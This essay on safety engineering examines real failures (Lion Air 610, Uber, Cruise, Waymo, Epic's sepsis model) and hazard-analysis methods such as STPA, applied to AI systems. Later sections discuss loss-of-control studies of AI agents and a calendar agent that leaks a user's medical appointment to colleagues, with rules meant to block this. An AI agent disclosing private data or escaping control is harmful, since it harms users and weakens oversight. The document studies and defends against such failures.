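Investigators have documented in-range failures in real systems. The five cases here involve an airliner, three makers of driverless cars and a hospital warning score. Most became public because somebody died or was hurt, or because cameras repeatedly recorded the same violation. Cases selected this way cannot show how often such failures happen. Four of the five also concern transport, where official agencies can demand a company's records. A similar failure in a warehouse or an office might never become public.

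### Lion Air 610: a wrong reading without any AI

Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose that measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls. Engineers had replaced the left sensor the day before, after warning flags appeared in place of the captain's speed and altitude readings. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the old sensor had an intermittent break in its wiring and that its replacement read 21 degrees too high.

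The aircraft's computers monitored the electrical circuits in each sensor and ignored its reading if they detected a fault. They could detect a broken wire, but not a constant error in a sensor whose circuits worked, so the engineers had replaced a fault the computers could detect with one they couldn't. A test after installation should have found the error. FlightGlobal reported that the photographs the engineer supplied as proof that the sensor had passed came from a different aircraft, and that the inquiry never established the test's result.

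On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the wrong angle-of-attack reading set off the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column. It also activated MCAS, a function that moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down at high angles of attack. The crew stopped MCAS by using the cut-out switches to cut power to the tail's electric motor, and continued to Jakarta. Afterwards they reported that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed, but did not mention the stall warning or the switches, and engineers cleared the aircraft to fly.

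At one moment on flight 610, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one −3. An aircraft can physically reach either angle, so both readings would have passed a check against fixed limits. MCAS works only when the wing flaps are retracted. KNKT's timeline lists 17 activations in the roughly four minutes after the flaps came up at 6:25 a.m., and each time the pilots trimmed the nose up again.

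The Lion Air pilots' displays warned them that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The computers calculate both partly from the angle of attack. A separate alert for the angle itself should appear when the two sensors differ by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Boeing had specified this alert for every 737 MAX, but the delivered software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle display, which about 20 per cent of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. The procedure for the alert called for no action, so even a working alert would only have informed the pilots.

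MCAS relied on one sensor and did not compare it with the other. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, KNKT concluded that this design made MCAS vulnerable and that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond had been wrong. Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would react within three seconds. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes the crash of a second 737 MAX in March 2019 after another single-sensor error. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and corrected the missing alert.

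### Uber in Tempe: valid labels, lost history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second) when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the sequence from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

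| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
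| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system could legitimately give any of these labels. It used an object's earlier positions and the usual behaviour of its class to predict where it would go. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It therefore treated a person walking across the road as a series of objects that stood still or moved along the next lane. Uber's designers had not provided for people crossing outside crosswalks, although its test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The driving system logged no sensor or system failure during the trip.

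When the radar first detected the woman, she was 107 metres ahead, and steady braking at 1.8 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in time. By 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 23 metres left, the car needed to brake at 8. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 to prevent unnecessary emergency stops, and the cap ruled out the only useful response left. When a situation called for more than 7, the software suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the danger or the person behind the wheel took over, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software then sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

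The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

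After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking on. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash without prompting the company to make any of these changes.

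### Cruise in San Francisco: when the fail-safe manoeuvre is the hazard

A driverless car that stops after a collision may block traffic or cause another crash, so designers can program it to pull over. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that its software classified the event as a side-impact collision and the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), and she survived with severe injuries.

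Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause, found that the system failed to detect the woman's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position. "Side impact" was a legitimate classification, and pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side impact. The car would not have dragged her if it had stayed where it first stopped.

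In this case, the protective function did respond, and the response injured someone. A manoeuvre towards a safe state can itself be the hazard if it is based on an incorrect assessment of what has just happened. Engineers therefore have to analyse the fallback like any other function, including what it would do if the software assessed the collision incorrectly.

The evidence on Cruise comes largely from investigations that the company commissioned. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the main investigator, the law firm Quinn Emanuel, had both Cruise and GM as clients. The programmer Dan Luu compared five news stories with the firm's report and suspected that the writers of four of them had not read it. Luu nevertheless describes the same sequence in his own notes, in which the car hit the woman, stopped, and then moved off again.

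California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. The department said this was partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision, according to a company statement republished by TipRanks. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event to officials but had not mentioned the dragging aloud, as Cruise acknowledged. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded after a collision.

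### Waymo and school buses: an old rule and a new release

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the cause to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

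Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path. This would be right if the bus were trying to pull out, but it was illegal and dangerous when children were getting on or off. The car's speed and steering could be ordinary in both situations. Waymo noted that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they drove past.

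The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after its cars began passing stopped buses more often, and the company updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so 12 citations in seven weeks is roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Police do not cite every violation, but even a long road test of the new release could have missed a fault this rare.

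Violations continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had documented nine. Atlanta's count begins in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed, so the release may not explain all of the violations.

At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and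 none of the six crashed. The car had reached a safe state and requested help, much as designers would want, but it drove on after a person sent a valid but incorrect reply.

The NTSB later added a 25 March 2026 violation to its investigation, Talk1370 reported. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA counted occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

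NHTSA has not yet found the fix inadequate. Most of the incidents came after the fix, perhaps partly because that period was longer. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry. The later incidents still show that the recall did not eliminate the behaviour, whatever their cause.

### The Epic sepsis score: valid numbers, missed patients

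Sepsis is an extreme and often fatal response to infection, and prompt antibiotics improve a patient's chances. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, offers a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from their record. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

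With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It still produced alerts in 6,971 stays, only about one in eight of which involved sepsis. Wong and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, and guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

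A score of 4 is a valid number whether or not the patient has sepsis. Staff would have struggled to notice the misses in daily work, because most patients do not have sepsis and having no alert looks normal. Overall accuracy would also have been misleading, because a tool that never gave an alert would have been right in 93 per cent of the stays. Wong and colleagues could find the misses only because they had the patients' outcomes to compare with the scores.

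The study covered a single hospital, and the model may have performed better elsewhere. Doctors also recognised many of the cases without it. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis (7 per cent of the total) whom doctors had not treated promptly. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training may improve the fit, but each hospital then has to test its own version.

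### Would conventional software have failed too?

Conventional software could have produced most of these failures, and in the case of Lion Air it did.

| Case | Plausible output | Mechanism | Role of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | Angle 21 degrees too high | Wrong value within normal limits | None |
| Uber | Vehicle, other or bicycle | Separately valid labels, with the history lost between them | Possibly the changing labels |
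| Cruise | Side-impact collision | Right manoeuvre for a different collision | Unclear |
| Waymo, autumn 2025 | The car is blocking the bus | Right action for a different situation | Unclear |
| Epic | Score below 6 | Missed cases that look like normal ones | Central |

Uber's labels may have changed because a learned classifier gave unstable outputs. But Uber's engineers chose to discard the object's history whenever its label changed, and a classifier built from hand-written rules would have had the same problem with an object that fitted none of the rules well. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles was also a design choice. In its recall report, Waymo attributed the fault to a new prediction method but did not specify whether that method was learned.

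The sepsis model depended most on learning, since its developers had fitted it to patient data from elsewhere. It was also a fairly simple statistical formula that always gave the same score for the same record. No investigator attributed any of the five failures to random variation in the software.

Accident reports may understate how much learned components contribute, because investigators can explain a written rule far more easily than a set of weights. The NTSB could describe in a sentence how Uber's software discarded an object's history, and Uber could then change that behaviour. The NTSB said the system never labelled the woman a pedestrian because it had no provision for people crossing outside crosswalks, but did not explain why the label kept switching between vehicle, other and bicycle.

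In four of the cases, another source had information that contradicted the faulty output. Flight 610 had a second angle-of-attack sensor, and the car in Tempe had Volvo's braking system. Either could have helped in time if the designers had let it intervene. The cameras on Austin's school buses and the diagnoses in Michigan could reveal the failures only afterwards.

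## How are hazards found when failure modes cannot be listed?

In all five cases, the system did something that would have been right in a different situation. Pushing an aircraft's nose down is correct when the wing is about to stall, and pulling over is reasonable after a minor side impact. An analyst can look for such mismatches without listing every way a network might fail, by taking each command the system can give and working out when it would be dangerous. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the best-known method of this kind.

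The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a problem of controlling a system rather than keeping its parts from failing. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Sensors in the lander's legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software would shut down the descent engines. The sensors also produced signals when the legs unfolded in flight. This was normal for these sensors, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. Nobody has recovered the lander, so this account is a reconstruction. If it is right, no part failed, and an analyst working through a list of part failures would have had no reason to consider the event.

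### The four steps of STPA

The analyst begins with losses, the outcomes that the people affected would not accept, such as death, injury or damage to property. Next come the hazards. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about ten, and none that names a part. "Brake failure" is therefore not a hazard but a possible cause of one. Starting from it would direct attention to broken brakes and away from working brakes that the software never applied. For the driverless vehicle in town, two hazards are enough:

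- H-1: The gap to an obstacle ahead is shorter than the vehicle's stopping distance.
- H-2: The vehicle slows too abruptly for the traffic behind it to stop.

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint on the whole vehicle. H-1, for example, becomes the constraint that the gap must stay at least as long as the stopping distance.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller sends commands, called control actions, to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses commands using a process model, its current information about the process. In the vehicle, the braking software is a controller, the vehicle's motion is the process, and the network's distance estimate is feedback. When the network estimates 45 metres for a trailer 28 metres away, the process model contains a 45-metre gap. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013)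 states that accidents often occur when the process model is wrong. The diagram can also include people. The engineers who release new versions of the network are controllers, and their feedback is test results and incident reports.

In the third step, the analyst looks for contexts in which each control action leads to a hazard. Thomas and Leveson (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, give the example of a computer that shifts a vehicle into park while it is moving. They describe it in four parts: the controller (the computer), the type (it gives the command), the control action (shift to park) and the context (the vehicle is moving). The same command is harmless when the vehicle is stationary, so the analyst needs the context to call it unsafe.

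In the fourth step, analysts explain how each unsafe control action could happen, or how a safe command could fail to take effect. They call these explanations loss scenarios.

### The brake command, type by type

Unsafe control actions come in four types. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give a dangerous one, give one at the wrong time, or apply one for too long or too short a period. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) groups commands given out of order with those given at the wrong time. The table applies the four types to the vehicle's brake command.

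| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not command braking while the vehicle is closing on an obstacle in its path | H-1 | The software must command braking for every obstacle in the vehicle's path |
| Given | The software commands full braking while the road ahead is clear and another vehicle is close behind | H-2 | The software must not command full braking unless an obstacle requires it |
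| Wrong time or order | The software commands braking after the gap has fallen below the stopping distance, or before it has cut power to the motor | H-1 | The software must cut motor power and then command braking while the gap is at least the stopping distance |
| Wrong duration | The software releases the brakes while the vehicle is still moving towards the obstacle | H-1 | The software must hold the brakes until the vehicle has stopped or the obstacle has left its path |

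Small timing errors can cause a collision. If the brake command comes 0.2 seconds late at 15 metres per second, the vehicle loses 3 of the 30 metres it needs to stop and hits the trailer at about 5.5 metres per second. If the command comes on time but the software releases the brakes after two seconds of braking, the vehicle is 2.5 metres from the trailer and still moving at 5 metres per second.

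The first two constraints conflict. A vehicle designed to brake for every obstacle will sometimes brake for false alarms, and each false alarm risks H-2. Uber's engineers made the opposite choice when they suppressed hard braking for one second to avoid violent manoeuvres. An analyst who fills in both rows of the table records this conflict before the vehicle reaches the road, though the table doesn't show how to balance the two constraints.

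### Why asking about context exposes in-range failures

Each row of the table refers to the real gap, path and traffic, while a range check refers only to the estimate. An analyst who has written "after the gap has fallen below the stopping distance" must then explain why the software would wait so long, and a plausible but wrong estimate is an obvious explanation. A pedestrian missing from the detector's list causes the error in the first row, and an imaginary obstacle causes the one in the second. Overestimating the distance to the trailer causes the late braking in the third row, and an estimate that suddenly jumps upwards during braking causes the error in the fourth. The analyst can find all of these without knowing which pictures would produce them.

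To find loss scenarios, the analyst goes round the control loop. The causes that Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, places on it include inaccurate measurements, delayed feedback, an incorrect process model, conflicting commands and faulty actuators. For the late brake command, these prompts might produce the following scenarios:

- The network overestimates the gap to the trailer, and the software has no other measure of it.
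- The estimate was correct when the camera took the picture but is 0.3 seconds old, and the vehicle has moved 4.5 metres since.
- The estimate is correct and current, but the road is wet. The vehicle can brake at only 3 metres per second squared and needs 45 metres to stop, while the software still assumes 30.
- Engineers have retrained the network to improve its performance at night and have not repeated the tests with trailers.

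No part has broken in any of these scenarios, but each leads to a different requirement. For the wet road, the stopping distance must depend on grip. For the stale estimate, each estimate must carry a time stamp. For the trailer, the vehicle must either keep a margin larger than any overestimate it might encounter or compare the estimate with a measurement that does not come from the camera.

The analyst still has to think of the context. Uber's designers did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks, and a team that shared their assumption could have completed an STPA table without mentioning such people. STPA also doesn't make the network better at judging trailers, and it produces no probabilities, so it doesn't show which scenario is most urgent.

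Leveson and Thomas claim much more for STPA. They write that in every comparison they know of, it found all the scenarios that fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP found, plus many others, at much lower cost. In some cases, they say, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. However, they are the method's main advocates, and they cite workshop presentations in general as evidence rather than particular studies.

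### FMEA and HAZOP on the same function

An FMEA of the braking function is a good way to find broken parts such as a leaking brake line, which an STPA might cover only as "faulty actuator". The FMEA would miss the wet road, because no part fails. INCOSE, the international society of systems engineers, makes the same distinction in a presentation, assigning parts that are unreliable but not dangerous to FMEA, and systems that are reliable but dangerous to STPA. Where unreliability itself causes the danger, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA all apply.

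The analyst can list "estimate too long" in the FMEA but will struggle to rank it. In a common version, the analyst scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three numbers. A fatal overestimate that passes every check scores 10 for severity and 10 for detection. The analyst can take the occurrence score for a leaking brake line from repair records, but nobody knows how often the vehicle will meet an object that the network misjudges. The occurrence score for the overestimate could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 10, and the product anywhere from 100 to 1,000.

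A HAZOP team cannot list the pictures that would cause "more distance", but it can apply the guide words to the training data as well as to the output. This helps it identify defects that somebody can look for in the data. "No" might suggest a dataset without any trailers, and "less" might suggest one with few pictures taken at night. "Other than" might suggest labels that give the distance to a trailer's wheels instead of to the rear edge of its load.

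In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) used FMEA in a similar way and also ran STPA on the same system, a text-to-image model used by professional artists. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who develop or evaluate such models. For the training data, their FMEA treated each of six filtering steps as a function that could fail. For example, a filter for sensitive records might not work at all, might let some through, or might also remove harmless records. They found 22 failure modes this way, and 22 unsafe control actions with STPA, which they applied to four decisions about the filters.

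The two lists overlapped. Both included a language filter that mistakes newly coined English words for foreign ones, so that the model never learns the vocabulary of the social groups that coined them. The filter would run normally and produce a dataset that looked fine. The STPA also found problems between teams. In one, ethics and legal staff send their requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. An FMEA of the filtering steps would miss this problem because it doesn't cover how the teams work together.

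They then analysed a product that combines the image model with one filter for requests and another for finished pictures. FMEA gave 14 failure modes and STPA gave 16 unsafe control actions. These totals do not show which method is better, because the same researcher led both analyses using the same information and could easily have carried ideas from one to the other. The team also described its lists as illustrations rather than complete analyses, and none of its members had ten or more years of experience in safety engineering. The kinds of problem each method found are more informative than the totals. A fairer test would have separate teams of equal experience analyse the same system with known faults planted in it.

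### Do methods built for hardware suit learned behaviour?

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI systems. Engineers developed these methods for hardware, where they know what each part should do and have measured how often identical parts fail at random. Software failures are systematic, and in her view treating them as random does not measure safety and draws attention away from the design flaws that cause them. Another limitation is that FMEA covers defects in individual components, while many harms from AI emerge from the behaviour of the whole system.

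The stricter methods used for software do not solve the problem either, because they depend on engineers being able to determine what a program does from how they design and build it. Khlaaf points out that the design of a learned model determines only how it learns, not what it will learn.

Her objection to failure rates is persuasive, because the occurrence score for the trailer has no basis. She also rejects hardware methods because AI models are non-deterministic. This is less convincing, since the analyst would have no basis for an occurrence score even if the network were perfectly repeatable.

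But an FMEA can be useful without numbers. Khlaaf accepts that it can find component defects if analysts use it within a broader assessment. She also accepts that faults in the software around a model matter, and cites a case in which a coding error produced an invalid number and caused uncontrolled acceleration. An analyst could have anticipated that failure by asking the ordinary FMEA question of what happens when a component passes on an invalid value. The analysis of the text-to-image product also included failure modes that an analyst can identify without knowing what the model has learned, such as a request filter that blocks nothing and a generator that takes too long.

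For the vehicle, this suggests using FMEA for the camera, the computer, the brakes and the connections between them, and another method for what the network has learned. Khlaaf proposes assessing the risk of the whole system within a defined operational design domain. She would extend that idea from vehicles to other AI, so that assessors examine a general-purpose model separately for each intended use. Her proposal does not cover how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard, which she describes as an open problem.

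### ISO 21448: danger without malfunction

The automotive standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning dangers that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has malfunctioned. It complements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too heavily on an assistance system.

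The central term in ISO 21448 is functional insufficiency. An insufficiency may be in the specification, for instance if nobody specified how the vehicle should treat a person walking a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road. It may also be in performance, when a sensor or algorithm cannot do what the specification requires. A triggering condition is a feature of a driving scenario that causes an insufficiency to produce hazardous behaviour.

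Suppose the network estimates an object's distance partly from the lowest point at which the object blocks the view of the road. A trailer with a high deck leaves some of the road visible underneath, so the network overestimates its distance. Reliance on that cue is the functional insufficiency, and a high-decked trailer in the vehicle's path is the triggering condition. The network may have relied on the same cue for years without harm, because nearly all the other objects it detected extended almost to the ground.

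The standard divides all possible scenarios into four areas.

| Area | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known and not hazardous | A stationary car in daylight, which the vehicle has stopped for in tests |
| 2 | Known and hazardous | The high-decked trailer, after an engineer has discovered the overestimate |
| 3 | Unknown and hazardous | The same trailer, before anyone has discovered the overestimate |
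| 4 | Unknown and not hazardous | A horse-drawn carriage that nobody has tested but that the network would judge correctly |

Engineers reduce area 2 by improving the function or restricting its use. They might add a radar, or keep the vehicle off roads that lead to a timber yard. They reduce area 3 by searching for triggering conditions through analysis, simulation and driving. A successful search moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, so the list of known problems grows even though the vehicle is no more dangerous than before. The standard requires engineers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They do not have to empty area 3, and nobody could show that they had.

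STPA and HAZOP can help with the search. An STPA loss scenario such as "the network overestimates the gap" identifies an insufficiency, and HAZOP guide words applied to objects, light and weather suggest conditions that might trigger it. Neither method estimates the size of area 3.

Updates can also enlarge area 3, the hazardous scenarios that the maker doesn't know about. If a change such as Waymo's new prediction method introduces a fault in how the car handles school buses, and the maker doesn't repeat its school-bus tests, the affected scenarios move into area 3. The maker's records still place them in area 1, the scenarios known not to be hazardous.

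### Hazard analyses of AI systems

Several groups have applied STPA to AI systems. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) used it on three systems: a linear regression model that warns doctors in the Netherlands of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning program in Canada that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. The first two were still in development. For each system, they drew three control diagrams covering different stages from data collection to use. They concluded that the four steps of STPA carry over to AI with few changes, and turned their version into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

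They expanded the lists of losses to include privacy, comfort and creativity as well as injury, and they recommend drawing on published catalogues of harms from AI. They also widened the system's boundary to include the people and processes that produce the model. Developers choose the training data and the type of model, but they do not control what the model learns and may not understand it, so a boundary around the model alone would leave the analyst with little that anyone could control.

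The sepsis system shows why this can help with in-range failures. In one unsafe control action, the team preparing the data selects clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on them could score well on old records because the records contain the doctors' conclusions. In use, it might warn of sepsis only after a doctor had begun to suspect it, though every score it produced would be a valid number. An analyst looking only at the finished model and its test results could easily miss this problem. Rismani and colleagues also found missing feedback between the teams that collect data and those that train models on it.

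The study used no other method on the three systems and had no record of later incidents to compare with its findings. Four graduate students tested a draft of the guideline. The work therefore shows that people can apply STPA to such systems, but not that they find more hazards with it than with other methods. Using the guideline also takes time and expertise, and it represents all relationships as control and feedback, which fits an insulin pump better than two colleagues making a decision together.

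*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) supplies prompts for the fourth step. For each element of the control loop, it lists characteristics of AI that could cause a loss of control. The paper starts from the observation that an AI may operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard. It demonstrates the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages, but leaves systems with several interacting AI agents for later work.

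Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) came closer to a comparison in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They applied STPA and two other methods to a fictional AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that lets an AI agent write and change the company's internal code. The other methods were STECA, which checks a written plan for missing controllers and feedback, and FRAM, which traces how ordinary variation in daily work can add up to a danger.

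The three analyses produced complementary findings. STECA showed that the public documents name someone who can expand the use of a model but nobody who can reduce it. STPA drew attention to delays, since an order to stop the agent is useless if it comes after the damage. FRAM suggested that routine work can gradually erode the independence of safeguards without any single failure.

Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA but set them aside without trying them. They reasoned that fault trees depend on an identifiable triggering event, HAZOP on a process with a clear design intent, and FMEA on individual components. This reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't show what the older methods would have found. They also acknowledge that other analysts with the same documents would probably produce different control structures and different hazards. The same is true of any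 STPA, including the brake table, so one person's analysis is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

### Rules for agents that call tools

A language-model agent can call tools, such as an email program or a database, and decides which to use next. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive rules for an agent's tool calls that software outside the agent could enforce. In its example, an agent resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. A check on the email's format and recipients would find nothing wrong.

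Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy and the user's colleagues value prompt notice, so the losses are a leak of private information and a late or missing message. They derive two requirements from these losses: notification emails must contain only essential details, and the agent must promptly tell everyone attending an event when it changes. They then rewrite both as rules that software can check without interpreting ordinary language. No email may contain data labelled as private from its recipient, and an email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

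The proposed software would block some sequences of calls, require others, allow others without asking, and refer doubtful or high-stakes ones to the user. The referred group is meant to be small, because people who receive too many confirmation requests start approving them without reading.

To check the idea, Doshi and colleagues built a simplified model of the agent and its tools in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser examines every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. The agent could still move an event and notify the participants under the rules. This result applies to the simplified model, as Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent. They also did not compare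 their hazards with those from another method.

The two rules differ in how much they leave to judgement. Software can check whether an email followed a change from the order of the calls alone, but to block a leak it needs a correct privacy label on every piece of data. If a supplier's tool labels the title of the medical appointment "public", the email complies with the rule and still reveals the appointment. Alloy cannot find this error because it takes the labels as given. Doshi and colleagues suggest an "unsure" label that would make the software ask the user, but that helps only if whoever assigns the labels notices that the right one is unclear.

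Their version of STPA is also shorter than the handbook's. They go from losses to dangerous behaviour without describing a control structure or working through the four types of unsafe control action. Applying those types to the email tool would raise further questions, such as what happens if the agent announces a new time before the calendar has accepted it. The second rule puts the two calls in the right order but does not require the calendar change to have succeeded.

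Engineers increasingly use language models to do the analysis itself, and the resulting lists can look complete when they are not. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) brings together studies of this problem. In one set of model-written hazard analysis responses, 64 per cent contained useful information. Four leading models produced valid HAZOP scenarios only 19 to 37 per cent of the time, and an expert needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions from ChatGPT-4. Newer models may do better. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that prevents one kind of gap by making the model fill in all four types of unsafe control action for every control action or explain why one does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A full table can still lack the context that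 matters, as the brake table would if nobody had thought of a high-decked trailer. Siddique estimates, but has not measured, that engineers who start from a model's list spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking what is on it, which leaves less time to look for what is missing. As one remedy, Siddique proposes that engineers complete their own analysis first and only then ask the model for gaps.

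## How is an operating envelope set, and how does a system notice leaving it?

A hazard analysis lists contexts in which a system is dangerous. Engineers can redesign the system to be safe in some of them and forbid its use in others. If the distance network performs poorly in fog, for example, the maker can declare that the vehicle does not drive in fog. This restriction works only if the vehicle can detect fog. It also doesn't address the hazard of the high-decked trailer, which may appear in perfect weather on a permitted street.

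### Writing the operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) records this usual definition, which comes from J3016, a standard on driving automation from the engineering association SAE International. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that may drive only in a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour (11 metres per second).

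ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), also known as ISO 34503, provides a common format for such descriptions. It sorts conditions into scenery, which covers roads, junctions and other things that stay in place; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, meaning the traffic and the vehicle itself. A statement can include a condition, exclude it or allow it only in combination with another. Boundaries must be objective, so "good weather" would not be enough. Part of the domain for the driverless vehicle in town might look like this:

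| Category | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped town streets with marked lanes | Level crossings, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight; rain below 0.25 centimetres per hour | Snow; fog with visibility below 250 metres |
| Dynamic elements | Road vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians; own speed up to 15 metres per second | Trams |

A conditional statement could also limit the vehicle to 12 metres per second on a wet road. If the vehicle can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it travels 6 metres during the half-second delay and 24 metres while braking. The total of 30 metres equals the stopping distance assumed in the software.

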